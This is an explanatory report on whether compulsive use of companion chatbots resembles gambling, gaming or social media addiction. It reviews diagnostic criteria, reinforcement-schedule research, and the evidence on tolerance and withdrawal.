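# What research on gambling, gaming and social media addiction implies for evaluating companion chatbots

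## What is a behavioral addiction, and could using a companion chatbot be one?

A behavioral addiction is a lasting loss of control over an activity, rather than a substance, that continues despite serious harm to the person's life. The standard example is gambling addiction, which psychiatrists accept as a disorder in its own right. Much of the evidence for behavioral addiction in general comes from research on gamblers. Researchers later proposed the same description for video games, social media, shopping, exercise, sex and work, with mixed success, and since about 2023 some have proposed it for conversations with AI chatbots.

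The concern is greatest with companion chatbots, which are conversational AI systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. They answer at any hour and rarely contradict their users, so it is reasonable to ask whether some people will be unable to stop using them. "Compulsive use" is often a safer term for this than "addiction". It means that a person keeps using something despite intending to cut down, and it doesn't imply a diagnosis. Whether a stronger term applies depends on the definition, and clinicians' definitions for gambling and gaming differ.

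### Gambling and gaming in the diagnostic manuals

Two reference works define the main diagnoses used for behavioral addictions. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, now in its fifth edition (DSM-5, or DSM-5-TR since a text revision in 2022). The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the *International Classification of Diseases*, now in its eleventh revision (ICD-11).

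The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic Criteria for 312.31 Gambling Disorder* list nine signs, two of which have close parallels in drug addiction. The gambler needs to stake more and more money to reach the desired excitement, which is a form of tolerance (needing more of an activity to get the same effect). The gambler also becomes restless or irritable when trying to cut down or stop, which is withdrawal. The other seven signs are repeatedly trying and failing to cut back or stop; often being preoccupied with gambling; often gambling when distressed; often returning another day to win back losses; lying about the extent of the gambling; jeopardizing or losing a relationship, job or opportunity because of it; and relying on other people for money when finances become desperate. A clinician diagnoses the disorder when a person shows at least four of the nine signs within twelve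 months and the gambling causes clinically significant impairment or distress, unless a manic episode explains it better.

The threshold of four signs is a convention. The previous edition required five out of ten. The association dropped the sign about illegal acts and lowered the threshold after studies in the United States, Canada and Spain found that requiring four signs missed fewer cases and classified people modestly better. Because any four of the nine remaining signs are enough, two people can both have gambling disorder without sharing a single sign, and either of them can have it without tolerance or withdrawal.

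The American Psychiatric Association has only proposed a diagnosis for gaming. DSM-5-TR lists internet gaming disorder, along with caffeine use disorder, among the conditions recommended for further research. According to the association's *Internet Gaming*, a guide for the public, a diagnosis would require five of nine symptoms within a year, together with significant impairment or distress. Seven of the nine closely match signs of gambling disorder, although tolerance means needing more time rather than more money. The other two, loss of interest in other activities and continued play despite problems, replace trying to win back losses and needing a financial rescue. The gaming list is therefore the closer template for chatbots, whose users aren't betting money, although the proposal doesn't cover social media or general internet use.

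*Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* (2026) describes two criticisms of the list of gaming disorder symptoms. First, two people who qualify may share only one symptom, because a diagnosis requires just five of the nine. Second, some symptoms don't distinguish gamers with the disorder from those without it. For example, both groups report playing to escape bad moods.

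WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines gaming disorder as a pattern of behavior with three features, and does not ask clinicians to count criteria. The person has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority until it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities, and continues or escalates despite negative consequences. The pattern must be severe enough to cause significant impairment in personal, family, social, educational, occupational or other important areas of life, and would normally have been evident for at least twelve months. *Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders Diagnostic Criteria Changes and Innovations in ICD-11* describes gambling disorder as having the same three features and the same twelve-month period, which clinicians may shorten when symptoms are severe. The three features do not include tolerance or withdrawal.

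### Griffiths's six components

Most research on chatbot "addiction" borrows from a third definition, which comes from a psychologist and has no official standing. Mark Griffiths of Nottingham Trent University adapted it from earlier work by Brown. His starting point was that one can tell whether a behavior is addictive, in more than a metaphorical sense, by comparing it with the clinical criteria for established drug addictions. Griffiths (2005), in *The biopsychosocial approach to addiction*, defined six components:

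- **Salience:** the activity becomes the most important one in the person's life and dominates thinking, feelings and behavior.
- **Mood modification:** the activity reliably changes how the person feels, whether as a "buzz" or as escape and numbing.
- **Tolerance:** the person needs increasing amounts of the activity to achieve the former effect.
- **Withdrawal:** unpleasant feelings or physical effects follow when the person stops or suddenly cuts back.
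- **Conflict:** the activity sets the person against other people, against work or education, or against their own wish to stop.
- **Relapse:** the person returns to the earlier pattern after a period of abstinence or control, sometimes years later.

An addictive activity can be salient without crowding out the rest of a person's day. Smokers can smoke while doing other things, but on a 24-hour flight, smoking becomes the only thing that matters to them. Griffiths calls this "reverse salience". The same may be true of a chatbot that someone can use on the bus or under the desk, in which case their dependence on it would be visible only when they lose access.

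Griffiths holds that all six components must be present, and he questions whether a person who stops and feels no ill effects is really addicted. Griffiths (2019) restated this requirement and added that each component needs empirical or clinical verification. The requirement is in slight tension with a remark in the 2005 paper that addiction, like "mountain" or "tree", has no set of criteria necessary or sufficient for every instance. Griffiths probably intends the six components as a working rule for research, not as a claim about what addiction ultimately is. The rule is still far stricter than requiring four or five criteria out of nine, and a study that adds up answers to six questions without requiring all six has not applied it.

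Research on behavioral addictions may also be circular. Griffiths (2019) quotes Billieux and colleagues' observation that researchers had based many of the "new" behavioral addictions on the DSM criteria for substances or on Griffiths's own model. If a questionnaire's questions come from drug addiction, its results will be in those terms, whatever the activity. So it matters which of these definitions include tolerance and withdrawal, the two most drug-like signs. Researchers dispute the reliability of both signs even for gaming.

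| Definition | Rule | Tolerance | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling disorder, DSM-5 | Any four of nine signs within 12 months | Included, as larger sums of money | Included |
| Internet gaming disorder, DSM-5 proposal | Any five of nine signs within a year | Included, as more time | Included |
| Gambling disorder and gaming disorder, ICD-11 | All three features, normally over 12 months | Left out | Left out |
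| Griffiths's components | All six | Required | Required |

The same person could thus have a gaming disorder by WHO's definition and no addiction by Griffiths's, simply because stopping caused no distress.

### Heavy use and disorder

None of these definitions sets a threshold in hours. The American Psychiatric Association's *Technology Addictions* states that no specific number of hours is problematic. Two or three hours of play a night may be harmless for a child who does well at school and sees friends, but a warning sign for one whose grades are slipping.

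In the best-known illustration, Griffiths studied two online gamers who both claimed to play for up to 80 hours a week. He judged only the second to be addicted, because "healthy enthusiasms add to life, addictions take away from it." The first was 21, single and unemployed, and had played *World of Warcraft* for 10 to 14 hours a day since leaving university. Most of his social life was in the game, he felt better about himself for playing, and he reported no harm. He almost stopped playing when he found a job and a girlfriend. The second was a 38-year-old accountant with a wife and two children. Over eighteen months, his evenings on *Everquest* grew from three or four hours to as many as fourteen hours a day, and he called in sick to play. He tried to quit several times but never lasted more than a few days, and without the game he was moody, anxious and irritable. His employer fired him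 and his wife left.

The contrast is persuasive, but it rests on what the two men said about themselves. Griffiths calls them behaviorally identical in their gaming. They played for the same number of hours a week, but the accountant's play had escalated, and he had repeatedly quit and started again. The younger man's ability to stop also became clear only once he had a reason to. Before that, he had no job or partner for the game to damage, and a test that looks for damage will tend to classify people with little to lose as not addicted. This is a drawback when applying the test to companion chatbots, since some people use them because they are lonely.

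Far more people play online games than appear to have a gaming disorder. Przybylski, Weinstein and Murayama (2017) surveyed adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. According to the American Psychiatric Association's summary of their work, more than 65 percent of all adults had recently played online games, while 0.3 to 1.0 percent of the general population might have qualified for internet gaming disorder. Most players reported no symptoms. Przybylski and his colleagues suggested that distress over one's own gaming may separate a disorder from passionate engagement, though the evidence was mixed on whether people who met the criteria were in worse health than those who did not. Some later studies have found considerably higher prevalence.

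### Social media and chatbot use have no diagnosis of their own

Gambling disorder is the only behavioral addiction that the American Psychiatric Association recognizes in DSM-5-TR. The manual does not include social media addiction even as a proposal, and *Is Social Media Misuse A Bad Habit or Harmful Addiction?*, a 2024 special report in Psychiatric News, notes that the condition has no recognized diagnostic criteria. Under ICD-11, a clinician may record problematic social media use in a residual category for other disorders due to addictive behaviors, but the category has no criteria specific to social media.

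Chatbot use is also not an established disorder in either manual, according to Vasiliu's May 2026 review, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*. Vasiliu declines to propose such a disorder and instead describes a possible spectrum of problematic use linked to wider psychological and social vulnerabilities.

The American manual is being revised, but the revision has not changed this. In January 2026 the association published five papers on its plans, announced in *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026). The next version is planned as an online "living document", which could in principle add a new diagnosis faster than a printed manual if the evidence supported it. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the association had set no strict timeline, and the work was still in progress in May, according to Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the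 DSM in Progress* (2026).

The lack of a diagnosis does not show that nobody is harmed. WHO adds a condition to its classification when the category is useful and there is enough evidence that the condition exists, and it added gaming disorder only after clinics in many parts of the world had begun treating people for it. Research on chatbots is much newer than research on gaming. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 studies from a July 2025 search, of which three date from 2023, 13 from 2024 and 21 from 2025.

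### What counts as a companion chatbot, and how many people use one

In this report, a companion chatbot is any conversational AI that a company builds, or a person regularly uses, for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some are designed as companions. Replika, which launched in 2017 and now runs on a large language model, is the one researchers have studied longest. Others are general assistants such as ChatGPT, which people also use for homework and office work. The definition includes them because people's use can change over time. Dagnino and colleagues point to evidence that people who start using an AI system for practical tasks may gradually become emotionally engaged with it without quite noticing.

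A definition by use makes companion users hard to count. Vasiliu cites a figure of more than 987 million people who use generative AI chatbots worldwide. That total includes everyone who uses a chatbot to draft an email or debug a program, so it doesn't show how many regularly use one for company. If one percent did, they would number nearly ten million, but that percentage is hypothetical. The research on problematic use can't supply the real share either, because more than half of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed drew on college or university students, and 17 came from China.

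Those studies also use terms loosely. Most are presented as research on "dependence", but that word means addiction in some, compulsive use in others, and handing too much of one's thinking to a machine in others. One study of "problematic use" is about plagiarism and cheating. Dagnino and colleagues sort the literature into three strands: addiction or compulsive use, cognitive overreliance, and emotional dependence. Being unable to write an essay without ChatGPT is cognitive overreliance and tells us little about companionship. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or closeness so heavily that being without it causes distress or the reliance crowds out other people. It can occur together with compulsive use, but a person may rely heavily on a chatbot without ever trying to cut down.

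Using a companion chatbot could in principle be a behavioral addiction. WHO's three features still apply if "gaming" is replaced with "chatbot use", and nothing in Griffiths's model is specific to games or gambling. But several of the signs also fit ordinary attachment. People in love think about the other person constantly, feel better in their company and are miserable apart, which amounts to salience, mood modification and something close to withdrawal. (Griffiths lists love among the behaviors that could be addictions.) A companion chatbot that did exactly what its makers promise might produce all of these in a contented user. Evaluations must therefore rely mostly on the remaining signs, especially failed attempts to cut down and damage to the rest of the person's life.

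A case Vasiliu describes shows how hard it can be to judge whether chatbot use is an addiction. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression, but no earlier addictive tendencies, gave ChatGPT the looks and personality of an idol he admired. He role-played daily, eventually with five virtual lovers, all based on her, who took up about two hours a day. His sleep and work suffered, and he reported rumination and considerable stress. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the five with two figures who resembled caring sisters and ruled out romantic themes. He gradually improved over the next ten days. Two hours a day is a small fraction of what the contented 21-year-old spent on *World of Warcraft*, but this man came to harm. However, he was able to change the habit when he decided to, so he was probably emotionally dependent, without the lasting loss of control that defines an addiction.

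## Do variable rewards drive compulsive use, and do chatbots deliver them?

A common explanation for compulsive gambling is that slot machines pay out unpredictably. Variable rewards, which come after an unpredictable number of actions or an unpredictable wait, supposedly keep people playing in a way that regular rewards would not. Writers have applied the same idea to social media likes, and some researchers now apply it to chatbots. The laboratory findings behind the idea are solid, but they support a narrower claim than the popular one and apply less well to chatbots than to slot machines.

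### Reinforcement schedules

In reinforcement, a reward makes the behavior that earned it more frequent. A reinforcement schedule is the rule for when the behavior earns a reward. Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner described the main schedules in the 1950s. *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules* (Baum, 2025) defines a ratio schedule as one where the reward depends only on how much the animal or person does. On an interval schedule, the reward becomes available after some time has passed, and the next action collects it. The required amount of behavior or time can be fixed or variable.

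| Schedule | When a reward comes | Example | Typical behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | After a set number of actions | A loyalty card that makes every tenth coffee free | A pause after each reward, then fast |
| Variable ratio | After an unpredictable number of actions | A slot machine | Fast and steady |
| Fixed interval | On the first action after a set time | Checking for a newsletter that arrives every morning | A pause after each reward, then moderate |
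| Variable interval | On the first action after an unpredictable time | Checking for an expected email | Moderate and steady |

Ratio schedules produce faster responses than interval schedules, probably because extra actions earn more rewards. If a pigeon pecks B times a minute and needs n pecks on average per reward, it gets B/n rewards a minute. With n at 10, going from 20 to 40 pecks a minute doubles its rewards from 2 to 4 a minute. On a variable-interval schedule with an average interval of t minutes, the simplest version of Baum's formula gives 1/(t + 1/B) rewards a minute, where 1/B is the average delay before the pigeon pecks again and collects the reward. With t at 0.5, the same doubling raises rewards only from 1.82 to 1.90 a minute.

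On a variable-ratio schedule, however, a pigeon's pecking grows erratic and then stops if rewards become too rare, an effect Ferster and Skinner called ratio strain. Interval schedules keep some pecking going no matter how rare the rewards are.

Behavior that earned only occasional rewards is also slow to die out once the rewards stop. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O'Malley and Tunney, 2016) gives a 9 percent chance of a win for a mechanical slot machine with three reels. If the chance is rounded to 1 in 10, the probability of 20 losses in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, so such a run isn't unusual. Someone who has won on every action will notice at the first loss that something has changed, but the slot player would have to lose 29 times in a row before the run had less than a 5 percent probability. Past losses don't bring a win closer, so even after 20 of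 them the average wait is still 10 actions.

Psychologists call this slow decline the partial reinforcement extinction effect, and it occurs in people as well as pigeons. James and colleagues had 122 people play a simulated slot machine that paid out on either 30 or 70 percent of spins, with a pause of either 3 or 10 seconds between spins. Once a player had won £10, the machine stopped paying without warning. Players with the lower win rate and the longer pause kept gambling longest after that, but players with the higher win rate gambled more while the machine was still paying.

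Occasional rewards generally slow extinction, whether or not they follow a variable-ratio schedule. According to *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, habits, meaning actions that people repeat without thinking about the result, form less easily on variable-ratio than on variable-interval schedules. Compulsively checking a phone for messages may therefore result more from a variable-interval schedule, like that of email, than from a variable-ratio schedule, like that of a slot machine.

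Reward prediction error is a more recent explanation of how rewards change behavior. The error is the reward received minus the reward expected. A positive error raises the expectation and makes the action more likely, and a negative error does the reverse. If a reward comes every time, the learner comes to expect it and the error shrinks to zero. If a reward worth 1 comes one time in ten, the learner comes to expect 0.1, so every win produces an error of +0.9 and every loss an error of −0.1, however long the learner plays. Many dopamine neurons respond to such errors, which is the source of the popular claim that variable rewards give people "dopamine hits". Yet the errors average zero, since one win of +0.9 cancels nine losses of −0.1. The basic theory therefore doesn't predict that people will prefer an unpredictable reward to a certain one of the same average value. Explaining compulsion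 requires a further assumption, such as that people can come to want a reward more without liking it more.

### Gambling machines

Slot machines combine variable rewards with very fast play, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes to harm. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017), a review, found that the evidence linking fast games to problem gambling was largely correlational. In one experiment it describes, people found faster machines more exciting and played more games on them, but did not spend significantly more money.

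In the best experiment on slowing play down, *A speed-of-play limit reduces gambling expenditure in an online roulette game*, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues recruited 1,002 experienced players and limited some of them to one spin every 60 seconds. Those players gambled less money because they made fewer spins and did not make up for it with larger bets. However, they also spent more time gambling, as *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* points out. That effect would make a similar limit a poor fit for companion chatbots, where time is the main thing many users lose.

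A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. It doesn't help predict the next spin, but Skinner suggested in 1953 that it encourages people to keep playing. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies of slot-machine features. Near misses reliably aroused players, and several studies found that they made people want to continue. Their effect on gambling behavior was much less clear. Three studies linked near misses to longer sessions, while three others found no effect on the number of gambles. The next bet was larger in one study, smaller in another and unchanged in a third.

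In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (2019), Pisklak, Yong and Spetch found problems with the most cited near-miss experiments. In one, by Kassinove and Schare, players who had seen near misses on 30 percent of spins kept playing for about ten spins after the wins stopped, while players who had seen them on 15 or 45 percent kept playing for six or seven. But a few very persistent players could have produced that difference. In another, by Côté and colleagues, a near miss came before every win, and players who saw one had a 75 percent chance of winning on the next spin. That gave them a good reason to continue, which players on real slot machines don't have. In Pisklak and colleagues' own tests, near misses did not make pigeons or people persist longer.

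Palmer (2022) nevertheless found in *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling* that near misses increased people's motivation, speed of play and next bet size. Near misses probably affect what a gambler does in the next few seconds, but nobody has shown convincingly that they lengthen sessions.

The evidence is more consistent for losses disguised as wins, in which a machine presents a payout smaller than the bet as a win. In Barton and colleagues' example, a player bets 75 credits across 15 lines and gets 30 back, and the machine plays its winning sounds despite the loss of 45. Five studies in the review found that such outcomes led players to overestimate how often they had won. *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020) reports an experiment in which the machine played a negative sound after these outcomes instead. Players then reacted to them more as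 they did to other losses.

Betting on many lines also brings more small payouts, because some lines can win even when the spin as a whole loses money. Players seem to like this. In one study that Barton and colleagues reviewed, 94 percent of players preferred machines with many lines. This makes it harder to explain the appeal of slot machines by the rarity of their rewards.

Design features also explain only part of how much people gamble. *The relationship between structural characteristics and gambling behaviour* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) used players' account data from a European online operator and found that the features it measured explained 7.7 percent of the variation in the number of bets per session. An earlier Norwegian study of gambling terminals found 42 percent. The Norwegian games varied more in the share of stakes they paid back, which may explain some of the gap. Both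 results are correlational, because players chose their own games.

### Loot boxes

Loot boxes are packages of random items that players buy or earn in video games. A box with a small chance of containing a rare item rewards players on much the same schedule as a slot machine, although some games guarantee the item after a certain number of tries. Surveys have repeatedly found that players who spend more on loot boxes tend to score higher on questionnaires about problem gambling.

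This evidence is only correlational. Loot boxes might lead players into gambling problems, they might attract people who already have them, or impulsive people might be prone to both. To isolate the effect of randomness, an experiment would have to compare random boxes with predictable purchases of the same average value. Spending too much on boxes is also different from gaming disorder, since a person can buy hundreds of boxes without losing control over how long they play.

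### Likes on social media

For social media, the best evidence comes from *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021), which analyzed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums about fashion and gardening. In its model, a person weighs the effort of posting again soon against the likes they would miss by waiting, and adjusts the gap between posts after seeing how many likes each one gets. This model described about 70 percent of Instagram users better than one in which likes had no influence. When a user's average rate of likes was high by their own standards, the gap between their Instagram posts shrank by about 18 percent, or roughly eight hours.

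Those figures are correlational, so Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment. For 25 minutes, 176 people could post memes as often as they wished, and they received likes that seemed to come from other participants. Each post got between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited about 11 percent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

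The experiment shows that likes influence posting, but not that unpredictable likes influence it more than predictable ones. The number of likes varied by the same amount in both halves, and only the average changed. Lindström and colleagues also say that their data do not directly address whether heavy social media use is addictive. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024), a larger follow-up on 16,613 Instagram users, found that adolescents are more sensitive to likes than adults, but it doesn't directly address addiction either. Both studies support reward learning, which people also show when they return to a good restaurant.

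### Where a chatbot's rewards vary

A chatbot answers every message. If the reply is the reward, the user gets continuous reward, whereas a slot machine rewards only some plays. Behavior that has been rewarded continuously dies out fastest once the rewards stop. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* (Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan, 2026) draws a similar contrast between the intermittent feedback of earlier media and the immediate, always available replies of generative AI.

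But replies differ in quality. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a dull answer once and a moving one the next time. Many products let users regenerate a reply, and some companion apps let them swipe for another version. If one version in ten is delightful, the odds work as they do on a slot machine, and the user needs ten tries on average to get a delightful one and has a 12 percent chance of getting none in 20 tries. Companion products can add unprompted messages and paid unlocks, which follow different reward schedules.

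| Feature | Closest schedule | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | Continuous reward of varying quality | Every message gets something |
| Regenerating or swiping | Variable ratio | A try may cost nothing, and the user can often go back to a better version |
| Unprompted message | Variable interval | A notification can remove the need to check |
| Random unlock for money | Variable ratio, as with a loot box | A known item at a fixed price is an ordinary purchase |

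Swiping also produces near misses, in the form of replies that are almost right. Unlike a near miss on a slot machine, such a reply can be useful, because the user may see how to reword the message. Pisklak and colleagues make the same distinction between slot machines and basketball, where a shot that nearly goes in helps the player improve. A person who regenerates replies many times may be chasing a lucky result or just editing a story carefully.

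*The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* (Shen and Yoon, CHI 2025) identifies four such patterns: responses that vary unpredictably, the immediate and visual presentation of responses, notifications, and empathetic and agreeable replies. Only the unpredictable responses and notifications are plausible variable rewards. The other two make a chatbot more consistently rewarding, so someone could accept all four patterns and still reject the comparison with slot machines.

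*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, classifies deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. Many of these choices don't involve variable rewards. For example, 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* describes a companion app, Cute AI, that shows the options "no problem" and "still leave cruelly" to users who want to leave. This may well prolong a session by making users feel guilty. Such catalogs help in deciding what to test, but they don't measure how much any feature increases use.

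One study tried to measure how rewarding AI is by comparing it with money. Robayo-Pinzon, Rojas-Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence*, asked 420 people, mostly university students in Bogotá, to make a series of hypothetical choices between continuing to use tools such as ChatGPT for one, two or four weeks and giving them up for money. The offers ranged from 10,000 to 100,000 pesos (about $2.40 to $24), payable either immediately or after three months. The sum at which participants switched to the money was meant to show how much they valued AI.

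Isbulan and colleagues cite this study as evidence that AI use was more reinforcing than money under certain conditions, but its figures do not support that. The average switching points were between 1,595 and 3,476 pesos, far below the smallest sum on offer. The averages and standard deviations are exactly what would result if every student had scored either 0 or 10,000, so the averages probably don't represent typical prices. If 10,000 meant that a student took the first offer, then with immediate payment, 35 percent took it to give up AI for one week and 17 percent took it to give up AI for four. Longer access would then be worth more to students, as one would expect, but the paper concludes the reverse.

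The switching points barely correlated with the students' scores on an AI dependence questionnaire (−0.05). The study covered general AI tools rather than companions, and it did not vary how predictable their replies were, so it cannot show whether variable rewards matter.

### Instant gratification as a rival explanation

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen et al., 2026) proposes, based on Reddit users' accounts, that chatbots may be hard to put down because they reliably give people what they want. In UBC News' summary, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), a chatbot can grant almost any request instantly and with little effort, whether the user wants a research assistant or a celebrity in love with them.

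Much of the evidence on older products fits the explanation that people use a product more when it rewards them more. In James and colleagues' study, players gambled more on the machine that paid more often, as long as it was still paying. In Lindström and colleagues' study, participants posted faster when they got more likes. Pigeons also generally peck faster on richer schedules. Variable rewards are most useful for explaining why people continue through long stretches of disappointment, and it isn't clear that users of companion chatbots face many of those. Both explanations could be true, since a chatbot can be reliably pleasant and occasionally wonderful, but they lead to different predictions about what a provider's logs would show.

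Reply speed is the easiest factor to study because replies slow down when servers are busy, for reasons unrelated to any particular user. If instant gratification drives use, people should send fewer messages and leave sooner when they have to wait. A few seconds' delay should matter less if they are mainly hoping for an exceptional reply. An analyst would need to measure both the number of messages and the time spent, because the roulette players who had to wait made fewer bets but stayed longer.

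Data on how users regenerate replies would be more informative. The log would need to record every version of a reply and which one the user continued from. If instant gratification drives heavy use, heavy users should mostly accept the first version, and stop regenerating once they get a good one. If variable rewards drive it, they should often regenerate a good reply in search of a better one, and sometimes go back to it after several worse ones. Regenerating many times in a row is weaker evidence, because the chatbot may just be bad at following instructions.

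The most direct test would compare users who received replies of the same average quality, but whose replies varied in quality by different amounts. If variable rewards drive use, users whose replies varied more should return more often, or at least persist longer if an update makes the chatbot worse. If instant gratification drives use, they should show no such difference. The provider would need to measure quality, for example through users' ratings of individual replies, and account for people who had already left because their replies were too erratic.

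Even a clear difference could reflect the kind of user rather than the reward schedule. Someone who writes adventurous stories may get more varied replies and also enjoy the product more. A provider could rule this out by randomly assigning users to faster or slower replies, and separately to more variable or less variable replies, while keeping average quality the same.

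## Are withdrawal and tolerance reliable signs of compulsive use?

Withdrawal and tolerance are the most drug-like signs of addiction, but neither shows on its own that someone has lost control. The evidence for withdrawal is reasonable in gambling disorder and much weaker in gaming and social media use. Tolerance is even less reliable, because people do more of an activity for many reasons besides needing more of it to get the same effect.

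### How the two ideas moved from drugs to behavior

Someone who drinks heavily for months needs more alcohol to get drunk, because the body has adapted. The same adaptation makes it unpleasant and sometimes dangerous to stop suddenly. *A critical review of "Internet addiction" criteria with suggestions for the future* points out that nobody had shown a matching biological change behind the withdrawal that gamblers and internet users report. It adds that some researchers consider tolerance neither necessary nor sufficient even for drug addiction.

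Much of what smokers go through when they quit is psychological, and researchers measure it by asking about irritability, low mood, craving and poor concentration. A lack of biological signs therefore doesn't rule out withdrawal from gambling, gaming or social media. Tolerance is harder to assess because it means needing a larger dose, and these activities have no obvious equivalent to a drinker's amount of alcohol. The American diagnostic manual uses money for gamblers and hours for gamers, but social media has no agreed unit. *Generalised Versus Specific Internet Use-Related Addiction Problems* suggests that social media users may need to post more and more about their lives to see how others react, while gamers may need more skill, progress or status as well as more time.

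### Rising stakes and longer hours

Rising stakes in gambling are the most plausible case of tolerance to a behavior, with some physiological evidence to support it. *Tolerance in Internet gaming disorder* (King, Herd and Delfabbro, 2017) describes a 1993 study in which Griffiths measured gamblers' heart rates. Regular gamblers' excitement fell further after gambling than other gamblers' did, which suggests that gambling had a less lasting effect on them. But gamblers may also raise their bets for other reasons. Blaszczynski and colleagues found in 2008 that pathological gamblers tended to do so in the hope of improving their chances of winning, rather than to keep up their excitement.

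Rising stakes matter whatever the motive, because they cost money. On a game that keeps 5 percent of all bets, 500 spins at $1 each cost $25 on average, and 500 spins at $4 cost $100. This may be why tolerance predicts other symptoms fairly well in some gambling research. *The Predictive Role of Tolerance and Health Problems in Problem Gambling* measured gamblers' symptoms twice and found that tolerance the first time predicted several other symptoms the second time. Larger bets could produce that result by increasing losses, even if the gamblers found each bet as exciting as ever.

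To find out whether gamers need more hours, King and colleagues asked 630 adult players open-ended questions, including whether they had ever wanted to play for longer, and why. No one described a need for more time as such. They wanted to finish a level, beat a harder opponent, see more of the story or keep up with friends who had better equipment. Their standards also rose with experience, and one player wanted to prove that he was in the top 5 percent. On this account, players spend longer because their goals become harder to reach.

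The result is less striking than it sounds. Only 20 participants met the criteria for internet gaming disorder, based on self-report, and questions received 236 answers on average, so most participants left a typical question blank. Gamers who had become tolerant might also say, much as these players did, that easy wins no longer satisfied them. King and colleagues suggest that researchers could redefine gaming tolerance in this way, though they accept that dropping it might be simpler.

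*Altered reward processing in pathological computer gamers* cites a study in which students who met the criteria for internet gaming disorder reported a steeper increase in playing time than other students. Tolerance would explain this, but so would a growing interest in gaming. Billieux and colleagues, whom King and colleagues quote, argue that people spend more time on an activity for various reasons, especially early on, and that most of these are unrelated to tolerance.

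A player may spend more hours on a game because of tolerance, or because of growing interest or skill. Tolerance should make an hour of play less satisfying than it was a few months ago, while growing interest or skill should make it at least as satisfying. Researchers can't tell which is happening from a record of rising hours or by asking whether players spend more time than before.

### What happens when gamers stop

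Most of the early evidence on gaming withdrawal came from asking gamers about it. *Withdrawal symptoms in internet gaming disorder* (2016) reviewed 34 studies and called the evidence "very underdeveloped". Irritability and restlessness were the most consistent symptoms, but none of the seven treatment studies reported how symptoms developed after people stopped playing. *Withdrawal, Withdrawal Symptoms, and Craving in Gaming Disorder* (Bočanová, 2024) reviewed 29 studies and still found inconsistent definitions and mostly short periods of abstinence. Players with the disorder were more depressed and anxious than regular players and had stronger cravings. This is weak evidence of withdrawal, since they may be more depressed and anxious even while playing.

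A stricter definition of withdrawal would help. *Conceptualization and Measurement of Withdrawal Symptoms in Gaming Disorder* (Starzec, Śpiewak and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier work to set one, in which distress counts as withdrawal only if it lasts for hours or days after the person stops playing and disappears once they play again. A teenager's anger at a parent who has just switched off the console doesn't qualify. Many questionnaires can't make this distinction, because they cover withdrawal in a single question.

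Starzec and colleagues developed a longer questionnaire and surveyed 1,045 adult gamers. In the validation sample, its scores correlated moderately (0.48) with scores for internet gaming disorder. However, a one-time survey cannot show that symptoms begin when people stop playing and end when they resume.

In an experiment described in *Ecological momentary assessment in internet gaming disorder*, Killer, Klar and colleagues (2026) followed 25 young men and boys with diagnosed internet gaming disorder through a week of unrestricted play and a week of restricted play, in random order. Participants reported their feelings on a smartphone at least twice a day. They played for an average of 0.4 hours in the restricted week and 18.8 hours in the unrestricted week. Craving, stress and negative emotions were slightly lower in the restricted week, although the researchers had expected them to be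 higher. None of the differences was statistically significant.

| Average for the week | Unrestricted play | Restricted play |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of gaming | 18.8 | 0.4 |
| Craving | 43.0 | 40.6 |
| Stress | 24.0 | 20.9 |
| Negative emotions | 21.0 | 18.1 |

The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect. Four others dropped out after an initial week of measurement, and they may have been the people who would have found restriction hardest. Even so, a strong and general withdrawal syndrome should have been visible. The participants also stopped almost completely for a week when a researcher asked them to and paid them a modest amount, even though their disorder usually involves failed attempts to cut down. A short break arranged by someone else is therefore probably a poor test of self-control.

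### Giving up phones and social media

Researchers have run many more abstinence experiments on phones and social media, usually with ordinary users. In *Smartphone Restriction and Its Effect on Subjective Withdrawal Related Scores* (2018), Eide, Aarestad and colleagues randomly assigned 127 people in Norway, mostly students, to hand in their smartphones for 72 hours or keep them. They measured withdrawal with a questionnaire adapted from one for smokers. On its 1-to-5 scale, people without phones averaged about 1.6 and people with phones about 1.4. The difference was statistically significant but small, about a third of a standard deviation, and both averages were near the bottom of the scale. The two groups did not differ significantly in positive or negative mood.

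People often missed their phones for practical reasons. When Eide and colleagues asked the group without phones what had been difficult, 49 percent mentioned communicating with other people, 40 percent planning and 33 percent the lack of an alarm or clock. Only 13 percent mentioned social networking apps. Anyone who depends on a phone to wake up and meet friends will find a weekend without it more irritating, whether or not they use it compulsively.

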